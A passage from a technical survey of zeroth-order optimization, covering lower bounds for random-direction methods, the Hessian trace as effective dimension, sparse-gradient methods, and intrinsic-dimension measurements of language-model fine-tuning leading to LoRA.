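Using more evaluations per step does not avoid the penalty. With m evaluations on each batch, the lower bound becomes proportional to GR√(d/(mT)), so for m up to about d it depends only on the total number of evaluations, mT. The bowl calculations in the previous section showed this for random directions, and the lower bound extends it to every method.

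Duchi and colleagues had matching upper and lower bounds for smooth losses, but a gap of √(log d) remained for losses with kinks. Shamir (2017), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback*, closed it by using the symmetric difference between θ + εu and θ − εu. For example, at the minimum θ = 0 of the loss L = |θ|, the one-sided difference L(εu) − L(0) equals ε in every direction, so the estimate has length d even though the point is already optimal, while the symmetric difference is zero. For Lipschitz losses in general, Shamir showed that the mean squared length of the symmetric estimate is at most a constant times dG². In high dimensions, such a loss is nearly constant over most of a small sphere, so the two values usually differ by only about Gε/√d.

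The table gives the best possible worst-case errors, leaving out constants and, in the last three rows, every quantity except d, T and δ.

| Measurement per step | Losses | Error after T steps | Steps to reach error δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch gradient | Convex | GR/√T | G²R²/δ² |
| Two values, same batch | Convex | GR√(d/T) | dG²R²/δ² |
| One value, separate noise | Convex | at least d/√T | at least d²/δ² |
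| One value, separate noise | Smooth, strongly convex | d/√T | d²/δ² |
| One value, separate noise | Quadratic | d²/T | d²/δ |

For the third row, no method known at the time came close to the lower bound. The method in *Stochastic convex optimization with bandit feedback* (2011) has an error of order d¹⁶/√T. Even in 2024, *A simple and improved algorithm for noisy, convex, zeroth-order optimisation* suggested that a regret of order d²√T was attainable, which corresponds to an error of order d²/√T.

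### From worst cases to neural networks

A lower bound of this kind shows that each method does poorly on some loss in the class, not that it is slow on any particular loss. Small changes in the assumptions can also change the rate. Shamir's 2012 paper gives an example in ridge regression, which fits a linear predictor by squared error with a penalty on large parameters. If each reading uses one random example whose input vector has bounded length, one evaluation per step is enough for an error of order d/T. With generic noise, the worst-case error for quadratic losses is of order d²/T. The difference, a factor of about a thousand when d = 1,000, comes entirely from the structure of the noise.

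The bounds also hold for any larger class of losses, as Jamieson and colleagues pointed out for theirs, because the larger class still contains the hard bowls. In that sense they cover non-convex problems such as neural network training. But they apply only to the worst case in a class, so they don't show how hard the added losses are.

Putting a network's parameter count into the formula d/δ² shows that the method is hopeless for large models only if the loss of a pretrained model depends about equally on billions of independent directions, and none of the theorems establishes that. It was still natural to conclude that the method was hopeless. Duchi and colleagues advised using gradients wherever d evaluations take much more compute than one gradient, and neural networks are an extreme case because backpropagation takes so little compute. The advice is sound when memory is plentiful and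 nothing is known about the loss. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues described the accepted theory as predicting that such methods would be catastrophically slow on large models.

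## When curvature is concentrated, the number of parameters drops out, 2017 to 2023

The proofs of the lower bounds use losses in which every direction matters equally. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues gave a simple example of a loss whose parameter count can double without slowing evolution strategies. Later work replaced d in the bounds with quantities that measure how many directions matter. The most useful of these is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

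### Copying the inputs of a regression

Salimans and colleagues acknowledged that evolution strategies resemble finite differences and so should scale badly with the number of parameters. They responded with the example of a linear regression that predicts a number from an input vector x as x·w. If the model is given every input twice, it has two parameter vectors, u and v, and predicts x·u + x·v = x·(u + v). This doubles the number of parameters, but the model can make exactly the same predictions as before, and only the sum u + v affects the loss.

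If we replace w with u + v and perturb u and v independently with standard deviation ε, their sum varies with standard deviation √2·ε. Each update also changes both u and v, so the sum moves further than w did. To reproduce the original run exactly, we have to divide the standard deviation by √2 and the learning rate by 2. Salimans and colleagues wrote that both should be divided by two, which makes the perturbation of the sum narrower than the original by a factor of √2. On a quadratic loss, this makes no difference for a mirrored pair of perturbations, because the pair gives the exact slope at any width.

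Copying the inputs doubles d, the largest curvature ℓ and the squared length of the gradient, so the drop guaranteed by the descent lemma, |g|²/(2(d + 2)ℓ), falls by almost half even though the real drop stays the same. Half of the directions in the larger model raise u and lower v by the same amount. The loss is flat along these directions, but the lemma's bound uses the largest curvature for every direction.

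Salimans and colleagues also compared two network sizes on Atari games and got slightly better average scores with the larger one. They suggested that larger networks have fewer local minima. Neither this comparison nor the regression example shows how many of a real network's parameters are redundant, because its extra parameters are not exact copies.

### What one random step costs

On a quadratic loss, we can calculate the average effect of a random-direction step exactly. A step with learning rate s against the estimate ĝ = (z·g)z changes the loss by

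−s(g·ĝ) + ½s² ĝᵀHĝ

The first term averages −s|g|². For the second, choose perpendicular axes with the first one along g. Then (z·g)² is |g|²z₁², and zᵀHz is the sum of Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over all i and j. The terms with i ≠ j average to zero. In the others, z₁²zᵢ² averages 3 when i = 1 and 1 otherwise. The result is |g|² times the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is the trace, plus 2|g|²H₁₁, which equals 2gᵀHg. The expected change in the loss is therefore

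−s|g|² + ½s²(|g|² tr H + 2gᵀHg)

Let h = gᵀHg/|g|² be the curvature along the gradient, and suppose it is positive. The best learning rate is 1/(tr H + 2h), and the loss then drops by |g|²/(2(tr H + 2h)) on average. The best gradient descent step has a learning rate of 1/h and lowers the loss by |g|²/(2h). For a single step, the slowdown factor is the ratio of the two drops:

2 + tr H / h

If all d curvatures equal c, the trace is dc and h is c, so the slowdown is d + 2. Duplicating the inputs of a regression doubles both the trace and h, so the slowdown does not change. With n directions per step, the slowdown is 1 + (tr H/h + 1)/n.

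The slowdown depends on the direction of the gradient as well as on the curvatures. In the valley L = 5θ₁² + ½θ₂², the trace is 11. At the point (1, 0), the gradient points along the steep axis, h is 10, and the slowdown is 3.1. At (0, 10), the gradient points along the gentle axis, h is 1, and the slowdown is 13, far more than d + 2 = 4. From there, a gradient step can go straight to the minimum, but a random step also moves θ₁, so it has to be short to avoid climbing the steep sides.

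Gradient descent usually runs at a fixed learning rate of about 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, because much longer steps can make it diverge. At that rate, its loss is guaranteed to drop by at least |g|²/(2ℓ) per step. The curvature along the gradient, h, is at most ℓ, so a random-direction method with learning rate 1/(tr H + 2ℓ) has a guaranteed average drop of |g|²/(2(tr H + 2ℓ)). The guaranteed drop for gradient descent is therefore larger by a factor of 2 plus the effective rank, which is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue.

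The one-step formula also holds for training on small batches, with the curvature along the batch gradients in place of h. Batch noise slows both methods, and the trace determines how much slower the random-direction method is.

### Tiny eigenvalues can add up

Consider a quadratic loss with a billion parameters. Ten eigenvalues of its Hessian are 1, and all the others equal a small number e. The run starts with the loss already minimized in the other directions, so the gradient lies entirely in the ten steep ones and h is 1. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 removes the whole loss in one step, whatever e is. The table shows results for a method that uses one random direction per step. The last column gives the number of steps needed to bring the average loss down to 1% of its starting value, with the best constant learning rate for each e.

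| e | Trace | Slowdown on the first step | Steps to 1% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 53 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 110 | 112 | about 19,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100,010 | 100,012 | about 19 million |

All three losses would look the same on a plot of their eigenvalues, with ten large values followed by a line at zero. But a billion curvatures of 10⁻⁴ add up to 100,000, and every random step moves the parameters in all of those directions. So even when a loss looks low-rank, fast training requires the tiny eigenvalues to have a small sum. This sum is easier to measure than the individual eigenvalues, because the curvature along random directions averages to the trace.

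The last column grows faster than the first-step slowdown because sideways movement accumulates. For e = 10⁻⁷, the best learning rate for the first step is 1/112. A run that keeps this rate brings the ten steep parameters close to their best values within a few hundred steps, but its random movement along the flat directions adds loss that takes billions of steps to remove. The total loss stalls at about 47% of its starting value, and reaching 1% requires a learning rate about fifty times smaller. The gradient is already tiny at the stalled point, so a guarantee that the gradient becomes small can hold while much of the loss remains.

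### The effective dimension of Yue and colleagues

The trace had replaced d in some results before 2017. *Randomized Methods for Linear Constraints* (2008) analysed a method that minimises a strongly convex quadratic along one randomly chosen axis at a time. If the method picks each axis with probability proportional to the curvature along that axis, the gap to the minimum shrinks on average by at least a fraction μ/tr H per step, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. *Randomized Iterative Methods for Linear Systems* (2015) obtained the same rate, up to a factor of 2/π, for the Random Pursuit method of Stich and colleagues, which does exact line searches along Gaussian directions.

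In 2023, Yue and colleagues turned the idea into a general theory. They define the effective dimension

ED_α = the largest value, over all θ, of Σᵢ |λᵢ|^α

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian at θ and α is a positive number that depends on the method. For a convex quadratic loss, ED₁ is the trace. If the loss is smooth with constant ℓ, ED_α is at most dℓ^α, and it equals that only if every direction has the largest curvature. Despite its name, ED₁ is a curvature and not a count of directions. Dividing it by ℓ gives a count.

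Their key lemma is a simpler form of the trace formula. For a convex loss, the average of ĝᵀHĝ is at most 3|g|² tr H. The next table compares the resulting bounds for quadratic losses with Nesterov's, without constants. As before, R is the starting distance from the minimum and δ is the remaining gap in the loss.

| Quadratic loss | Nesterov's bound on steps | Bound with effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
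| Convex | dℓR²/δ | ED₁R²/δ |
| Strongly convex | d(ℓ/μ) log(1/δ) | (ED₁/μ) log(1/δ) |
| Strongly convex, accelerated | d√(ℓ/μ) log(1/δ) | (ED₁⸝₂/√μ) log(1/δ) |

The first two rows come from a new analysis of the ordinary random-direction method, with a learning rate of 1/(12 tr H), which is smaller than the trace formula would allow. For the third row, Yue and colleagues designed a new method that adds momentum to random-direction steps. Its guarantee contains a constant of 57,600, so it shows how the number of steps scales but cannot predict the length of a real run.

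The convex bound fits the example with tiny eigenvalues. In that example R² is twice the starting loss, so R²/δ is 200 when the target δ is 1% of the starting loss. Multiplying by the trace of 110 gives a bound of 22,000 steps before constants, close to the 19,000 in the table.

The strongly convex bound must depend on d, because the trace of H is at least d times its smallest eigenvalue, μ. *Stochastic Spectral and Conjugate Descent Methods* (2018) makes this point about the corresponding rate for random axes. The bound still improves on Nesterov's. Gradient descent also takes more steps when μ is small, about (ℓ/μ) log(1/δ), so the slowdown relative to gradient descent is about tr H/ℓ, the effective rank.

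### Linear regression and power laws

Yue and colleagues proved that the effective dimension is small in two cases. The first is linear models, including linear regression, where the loss on each example depends on the parameters only through the dot product x·θ. If the second derivative of the loss with respect to that dot product is at most c, and no input vector x is longer than b, the trace is at most cb². (The paper prints cb, which is the same when b = 1.) The bound does not depend on d because the squared length of x is at most b² however many components x has.

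This result bounds the number of steps, not the slowdown relative to gradient descent. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions. The Hessian for squared error then has trace 1, and each of its d eigenvalues is 1/d. Because the loss curves equally in every direction, the random-direction method is d + 2 times slower than gradient descent. The step bound is independent of d only because the curvature shrinks as d grows, which also shrinks the loss at a given distance from the minimum. If each added feature is instead about as large as the existing ones, b² grows in proportion to d, and the trace may too.

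In the second case, the eigenvalues fall off as a power law, with the i-th largest at most C/i^β. ED₁ then stays bounded for β > 1, grows with the logarithm of d for β = 1, and grows like d^(1−β) for β < 1. For the accelerated method, the threshold is β = 2. The sums for a billion parameters and a largest eigenvalue of 1 show how much depends on the exponent:

| Size of the i-th eigenvalue | ED₁ | ED₁⸝₂ |
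|---|---|---|
| 1/√i | 63,000 | 7.5 million |
| 1/i | 21 | 63,000 |
| 1/i² | 1.6 | 21 |
| 1/i³ | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Yue and colleagues argued that fast decay is common by plotting the eigenvalues for two models of handwritten digits, a least-squares model and a three-layer neural network. Both are tiny by current standards, and researchers have since measured the spectra of much larger networks.

They also gave a theoretical reason to expect a small trace near the end of training. For a model that assigns probabilities to data, the Hessian of the average loss at the true parameters equals the Fisher information, which is the average of ggᵀ over examples, where g is the gradient on one example. Its trace is the mean squared length of those gradients. If the gradient lengths are bounded, the trace is too, regardless of the number of parameters. The argument assumes that the model's probabilities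 match the data, and it doesn't show how the gradient lengths change as models grow.

### Where the number of parameters survives

Outside quadratic losses, the guarantees of Yue and colleagues still contain d. For convex losses whose Hessian changes smoothly, their method needs about

ED₁⸝₂ δ^(−1/2) + d δ^(−2/7)

loss evaluations, leaving out logarithms and other constants, compared with dδ^(−1/2) for Nesterov's accelerated method. The first term grows faster as δ shrinks, so they call it dominant. With a billion parameters and eigenvalues of 1/i, however, it overtakes the second only when δ falls below about 10⁻²⁰. At any realistic accuracy the second term is larger, and it is at least a billion. Their bound for non-convex losses has the same problem, with terms ED₁⸝₂ δ^(−7/4) and dδ^(−3/2), where δ is now the target length of the gradient.

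Errors in the measured slope also introduce a dependence on the number of parameters, d. Yue and colleagues use one-sided differences, and both the curvature error and any error in the loss values add terms proportional to d. On a quadratic loss, symmetric differences would remove only the curvature error.

These results are upper bounds for particular methods, so they don't show that random-direction methods are slow on non-quadratic losses with a small trace. Yue and colleagues noted that their simpler analysis extends to losses whose changing Hessian stays below one fixed matrix, but they did not work out the extension. In the same year, Malladi and colleagues proved a theorem of that general kind for language model fine-tuning.

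### Losses that depend on a few directions

If a loss depends only on the position within some k-dimensional subspace, its Hessian has at most k nonzero eigenvalues, and the trace is at most kℓ. Golovin, Karro and colleagues (2019), in *Gradientless Descent*, had already shown that a method can benefit from such a subspace without knowing where it is. Their method draws random points around the current one at a series of distances, each half the previous one, and moves to the best of them if it improves the loss. Because it only compares losses and does not estimate slopes, it behaves identically if we replace the loss with its logarithm or any other increasing function.

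On a strongly convex loss with d parameters and condition number Q = ℓ/μ, stepping to a random point at the right distance has at least a ¼ chance of shrinking the gap to the minimum loss by a fraction of at least 1/(5dQ). If the loss depends on only k directions, that fraction becomes 1/(5kQ), where Q now describes the curvature within the subspace those directions span. This is because the part of a Gaussian step that lies in the subspace is itself a k-dimensional Gaussian step, and the rest of the step doesn't change the loss. The method can therefore take much longer steps, and the number of evaluations grows only with the logarithm of d, because the method has to search for the right distance.

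Golovin and colleagues called exact low rank too restrictive to be realistic, so they added a remainder that may depend on all d parameters but never exceeds r in size. Their guarantee holds as long as the gap is at least 60rkQ. For k = 10 and Q = 10, r can be at most 1/6,000 of the gap. The condition is strict for the same reason that tiny eigenvalues are harmful. A step of the right length for k directions is about √(d/k) times longer in the full space, and the remainder must stay small over that distance.

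### Sparse gradients

Another line of work assumes that most components of the gradient are zero or negligible. In *Stochastic Zeroth-order Optimization in High Dimensions*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2017) study a loss whose gradient has at most s nonzero components at every point, though not necessarily the same ones. They take n noisy readings of the loss at points θ + εz, where the components of z are ±1. Each reading gives one linear equation for the d unknown gradient components. When n is far below d, many gradients satisfy the equations, but a statistical method called the Lasso finds one with few nonzero components. On the order of s² log d readings are enough for an accurate estimate.

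This approach gets more out of each measurement than averaging (z·g)z because it uses the gradient's sparsity. However, Wang and colleagues prove error bounds that fall only as T^(−1/4) after T readings, or T^(−1/3) under an extra smoothness condition, while the best methods in low dimension achieve T^(−1/2). Their proofs also require exact sparsity, which they concede few practical functions have.

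*Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) relaxed this to compressible gradients, whose components may all be nonzero but must shrink quickly when sorted from largest to smallest. ZORO takes about s ln(d/s) measurements per step to recover the s largest components. For d = 1 billion and s = 100, that is about 1,600 measurements, and each step then makes nearly as much progress as a gradient step. For convex losses, the total number of measurements is of order s log(d)/δ, but only down to an accuracy limited by errors in the measured losses.

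In tests, ZORO had a modest advantage. On a portfolio problem with 225 assets, an adaptive version was twice as efficient as SPSA, Spall's method. In attacks on an image classifier, ZORO succeeded for 90% of the images, against 78% to 81% for three other methods, but used slightly more evaluations on average. Cai and colleagues observed that gradients become less compressible near the minimum. The method in *Fully Adaptive Zeroth-Order Method for Minimizing Functions with Compressible Gradients* (2025) still needs the gradient's components to fall off very steeply.

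*Zeroth-order Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) claimed that ordinary random-direction steps benefit from sparse gradients automatically, given a suitable learning rate, but Cai and colleagues found an error in the proof. It assumed that averaging a loss over Gaussian perturbations keeps its gradient equally sparse. They showed that this is false whenever the nonzero components differ from point to point, because the average mixes the gradients of neighbouring points. As far as they could tell, the theorems hold only if the same s components are nonzero everywhere. The loss then depends on s fixed parameters, and the result agrees with the trace formula.

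A small Hessian trace helps only if the curvature stays small over the whole length of a step, as one of their test functions shows. The function sums the squares of the 20 parameters largest in magnitude, so its gradient always has 20 nonzero components and its Hessian, wherever it exists, has trace 40 for any d. Yet the number of evaluations SPSA needed grew much faster with d than the number ZORO needed. The function has a kink wherever the 20th and 21st largest parameters are tied in magnitude, and the Hessian at a single point does not reflect nearby kinks.

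Sparsity also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the parameter space usually makes a sparse gradient dense, but it does not change the trace or the distribution of Gaussian directions. An explanation based on the trace therefore does not require that only a few individual parameters matter.

### Why the lower bounds still hold

The hard losses in the lower bounds all lack concentrated curvature. Shamir's bowl has curvature 1 in every direction, so its Hessian trace is d. Jamieson and colleagues' bound covers smooth and strongly convex losses, whose Hessian trace is at least dμ.

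The linear losses of Duchi and colleagues have a Hessian trace of zero, but the search must stay inside a ball. Sideways noise from the random steps adds up like a random walk, so the steps have to be small. This limit on step size does not apply to a loss with long flat directions and no such boundary.

*Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Peng, Tang and Jia, October 2026) proves upper and lower bounds that include the trace. The bounds apply to losses that are smooth with constant ℓ, may be non-convex, and can be read exactly. Wherever the loss is below its starting value, the Hessian must stay below one fixed matrix whose trace is at most ℓE. The number E thus limits the total upward curvature but not the negative curvature. Up to a constant, gradient descent needs N = ℓΔ/δ² steps to find a point where the gradient is shorter than δ.

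The Gaussian two-point method then needs at most 12EN + 26N + 3 evaluations, if it rejects every step that fails to lower the loss. When EN is at most d, every randomised method needs at least a constant times EN evaluations on some loss in the class. The slowdown is therefore of order E, and no randomised method can avoid it. Without a limit on the trace, the number of evaluations is of order dN. This matches the new result at E = d, where the trace limit adds nothing to ordinary smoothness.

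Peng and colleagues also found that the saving requires randomness. When EN is at most d, a deterministic method, such as probing the axes in a fixed order, needs on the order of d times the smaller of N and √(EN) evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 1 billion, E = 100 and N = 1,000, that is on the order of 10¹¹ evaluations, while the random-direction method needs at most about 1.2 million. A deterministic method needs about d evaluations to discover each new direction, because an adversary who knows the method in advance can choose a function that curves only in directions it has not yet tried. A random direction almost always has some component along every steep direction.

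If the trace alone caused the roughly thirtyfold slowdown in the fine-tuning runs of Malladi and colleagues, the average curvature over all 66 billion directions of their largest model could be only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the curvature along the gradient.

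## Measuring how many directions fine-tuning needs, 2018 to 2026

While some researchers replaced d in the theory with measures of curvature, others confined training to a few randomly chosen directions and recorded how many a network needed to learn a task. Pretrained language models often needed between a few hundred and a few thousand, though they had hundreds of millions of parameters.

### Training inside a random subspace

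Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wrote the parameters of a network as

θ = θ₀ + Pφ

where θ₀ is the starting point, P is a d × k matrix and φ is a list of k numbers. Each column of P is a random direction of length 1, and each entry of φ is the distance moved along one of them. θ₀ and P stay frozen, φ starts at zero, and training changes only φ. Backpropagation supplies the gradient g as usual, and the chain rule turns it into Pᵀg, the k slopes along the chosen directions. The optimizer uses these slopes to update φ, so the network can only reach points in a k-dimensional slice through its starting weights.

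The experimenter first trains all d parameters and records the score, usually accuracy on held-out examples. She then trains in random subspaces of increasing dimension k, starting small, until the score reaches 90% of the first score. This k is the task's intrinsic dimension.

A toy problem with 1,000 parameters shows why the method can work. The parameters form ten groups of 100, and the loss is zero when the first group sums to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. From any solution, the parameters can move in 990 perpendicular directions without changing any of the sums. Inside a random subspace of k dimensions, the ten requirements become ten linear equations in k unknowns. These equations almost never have a solution when k = 9 and almost always have exactly one when k = 10. In their experiment, Li and colleagues found the first solutions at k = 10.

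Real losses never reach exactly zero, so the experimenter has to choose a threshold. Li and colleagues chose 90% of the baseline network's performance because the dimension needed to reach 100% varied so widely. Matching a very well-tuned baseline could take nearly d dimensions. In other cases, training in the subspace had a mild regularizing effect that improved the score slightly and sharply reduced the required dimension.

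Their first real task was MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They used a fully connected network, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image. The table gives the results for MNIST and other problems.

| Task | Network | Parameters d | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
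| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, labels shuffled | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
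| Balancing a pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Simulated walking humanoid | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| Atari Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

The fully connected network needed only 0.4% of its dimensions for MNIST. Shuffling the pixels the same way in every image did not change this, because the network's architecture does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. LeNet's filters combine neighbouring pixels, and shuffling raised its intrinsic dimension almost fivefold. The fully connected network needed 3.8 dimensions per label to memorize 50,000 random labels. The CIFAR-10 figures are for reaching 50% accuracy.

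Li and colleagues also trained 20 fully connected networks of different widths and depths on MNIST. The largest had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimensions differed by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that difference was probably noise. In this range, each extra parameter added one more direction in which a solution could move without getting worse.

### Pretrained language models

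In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa, language models with roughly 110 to 355 million parameters. They wanted to know why plain gradient descent can tune so many parameters on a few thousand examples without just memorizing those examples.

The main obstacle was the size of the matrix P. For RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million parameters, and k = 1,000, it has 355 billion entries and takes up 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore used the Fastfood transform, a 2013 method that computes the product Pφ without storing P. It combines random sign flips, a random shuffle, a random rescaling and two multiplications by a Hadamard matrix, a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s. With a fast algorithm, the Hadamard multiplications take on the order of d log k operations,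 and the random components take up space proportional to d instead of dk. The resulting directions behave much like random ones, though they are not fully independent.

A second version of the method uses some of the k trained numbers as scaling factors, one per layer, and the rest as coordinates in the random subspace. Training can then concentrate the change in the layers that matter for the task. Because the scaling factors multiply the coordinates, the points the model can reach form a curved surface instead of a flat subspace.

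For each model and task, Aghajanyan and colleagues ran 100 trainings with k between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates each time. The new output layer that turns the model into a classifier was also inside the subspace, so training adjusted exactly k numbers. In one task, MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. In the other, QQP, it does the same for pairs of questions, with about 363,000. The table gives the dimension needed to reach 90% of full fine-tuning's score.

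| Model | MRPC, layer-scaled | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-scaled | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large's 207 numbers for MRPC work out to one for every 1.7 million parameters and fit in less than a kilobyte. Anyone with the original model and the random seed could use them to rebuild the tuned model.

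These figures offered an answer to the question about small datasets. Aghajanyan and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with √(k/N), where N is the number of training examples, and does not depend on d. The proof covers only models trained inside a subspace. It remained unknown whether ordinary fine-tuning, which can move in every direction, stays close to such a subspace.

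### Pretraining, model size and their confounds

To see where the low numbers come from, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 updates and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. The dimension fell steadily on all six, although pretraining included none of them. Easy tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, had lower dimensions throughout than ANLI, a set of reasoning questions designed to fool language models. The threshold was 90% of each checkpoint's performance with full fine-tuning, so later checkpoints had to meet a higher standard, which makes the downward trend more convincing.

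The evidence on model size is weaker. Among more than a dozen existing models from eight families, those with more parameters tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions on MRPC and other datasets. But these models also differed in their training data and pretraining methods. Training one kind of model at many sizes would isolate the effect of size, but Aghajanyan and colleagues did not have the resources to do it. The other influences can be large. In their table, BERT-Base needs nine times as many dimensions on QQP as RoBERTa-Base, which is similar in size. In the plain version, BERT-Large even needs more dimensions on MRPC than BERT-Base.

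In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) compared models from a single family, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They added small random noise to every parameter of each model and counted how often its score on a task improved. The share of helpful perturbations rose steadily with model size. This also suggests that good solutions fill more of the space around larger pretrained models, although the share is not an intrinsic dimension, since nothing is trained.

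Some of those improvements are superficial. Gan and Isola tested a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, by taking a majority vote among the best 50 of 3,000 noisy copies. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had already found the right answer and the noisy copies only corrected its format. On 12.3%, the copies solved a problem the original model had got wrong. Without pretraining, the method achieved almost nothing at any model size.

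### How a random slice can hit a solution

A random 10-dimensional slice almost always contains a solution to the toy problem, because the solutions form a flat 990-dimensional set in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Larsen, Fort and colleagues extended this reasoning to sets of any shape in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021).

They consider all the points with a loss of at most ε. A subspace through the starting point extends without limit, so all that matters is the directions in which these points lie as seen from the start. Larsen and colleagues therefore project the low-loss set onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting point and measure its Gaussian width w. This is half the distance the set spans along a random Gaussian vector, averaged over many such vectors and multiplied by the vector's length. For a flat j-dimensional ball of radius 1, w² is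 about j, so w² works as a kind of dimension. The smallest k that is likely to succeed is then

k* = d − w²

In the toy problem, w² is about 990 and k* is 10. By the same formula, the plain figure of 322 for RoBERTa-Large means that, seen from the pretrained weights, the set of good solutions has a w² within about 322 of 355 million, which is nearly the largest possible value.

The formula rests on Gordon's 1988 escape theorem, which shows when a random subspace will almost certainly miss a set. Mathematicians have proved the converse, that a larger subspace will almost certainly hit the set, only for sets that are convex on the sphere. For other sets, the larger subspace is only sure to hit the convex hull, which also includes the gaps between separate regions of low loss, where the loss may be high.

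In experiments on image networks with 20,500 to 272,500 parameters, the chance of reaching a given loss did jump from almost 0 to almost 1 as k passed a threshold. The threshold was higher for lower losses, and lower if Larsen and colleagues first trained all the parameters for a few steps and then drew the subspace through the new point. A random subspace is more likely to contain a good solution if it passes through a point closer to one. Pretraining may lower the intrinsic dimension of language tasks in the same way, by bringing the model closer to good solutions for many tasks at once, but the experiments did not include language models.

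For a quadratic loss with Hessian eigenvalues λᵢ, the threshold can be estimated directly. If the start is a distance R from the minimum, Larsen and colleagues' bound on w² gives, after rearranging,

k* ≲ Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + 2ε/R²)

A direction with much more curvature than 2ε/R² adds almost a whole dimension to the sum, and one with much less adds only a small fraction, but many small fractions can add up. In the previous section's example with a billion parameters, reducing the loss to 1% takes about 10 dimensions if all but ten eigenvalues are zero, but about 10,000 if the rest are 10⁻⁷.

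### From intrinsic dimension to LoRA

The most widely used result of this work is the training method that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). They cited both Li and colleagues and Aghajanyan and colleagues as their inspiration, and reasoned that if fine-tuning needs few dimensions, the change to each weight matrix might have a low "intrinsic rank".

A matrix of rank r is a sum of r matrices, each the product of one column and one row. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains only an added product BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. In GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, a square weight matrix can have 12,288 rows and columns, or 151 million entries. A rank-4 LoRA update to that matrix uses 98,304 numbers.

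Low rank is a different restriction from low dimension. A move in a random 207-dimensional subspace changes every entry of every weight matrix, and the change to each matrix generally has full rank. LoRA limits the rank of each change but lets training choose the directions, since it adjusts both of the matrices whose product is the change. It also trains many more parameters. For RoBERTa-Large, Hu and colleagues trained 0.8 million, almost 4,000 times as many as the 207 for MRPC, but they aimed to match full fine-tuning rather than reach 90% of its performance. The average score over eight language tasks was 89.0 with LoRA and 88.9 with all 355 million parameters.

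LoRA's success therefore supports the idea that fine-tuning needs relatively little freedom, but it does not confirm the much smaller numbers from random subspaces.

### Subspaces taken from a finished training run

If training can work along random directions, it should need fewer directions when they are well chosen. Larsen and colleagues tested this by training a network in full, extracting the main directions of its path through parameter space, and training again from the start along only those directions. Between 20 and 60 directions were enough to reach full accuracy on their image tasks.

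In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023) did the same with the base-size versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned each model on a task, saved a copy after every pass through the data, and took 32 directions from these copies for each of the model's 12 layers (64 for the largest task). The table gives average scores over eight tasks.

| What training may change in the 12 layers | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Base |
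|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.8 | 57.0 |
| A random subspace, 32 dimensions per layer | 72.5 | 71.1 |
| The subspace from the earlier run, 32 dimensions per layer | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Everything | 82.1 | 85.4 |

BERT closed about a fifth of the gap between frozen layers and full fine-tuning with random directions, and more than nine tenths with directions from the earlier run. However, the saved copies include the end of a successful run on the same task, so the subspace already contains something close to a known solution. Zhang and colleagues also built an eight-dimensional subspace for each layer from one saved copy for each of the eight tasks. BERT averaged 82.5 in this subspace, 76.5 when they left out the copy for the task being tested, and 70.8 in eight random dimensions. Directions from other tasks therefore help, but much of the benefit comes from having solved the same task before.

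The figure of 32 dimensions per layer also excludes the embedding layer, which converts words to vectors, and the final classifier. Both were fully trainable in every row of the table, and together they have more than 20 million parameters in BERT-Base. The totals are therefore not comparable with those of Aghajanyan and colleagues, who put everything in the subspace.

### Where small updates run out of capacity

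A low intrinsic dimension on tasks like MRPC does not mean that a small update can fit any dataset. The clearest evidence for larger models is in *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on an instruction dataset and a dataset of worked reasoning, using ranks from 1 to 512 and choosing the best learning rate for each rank.

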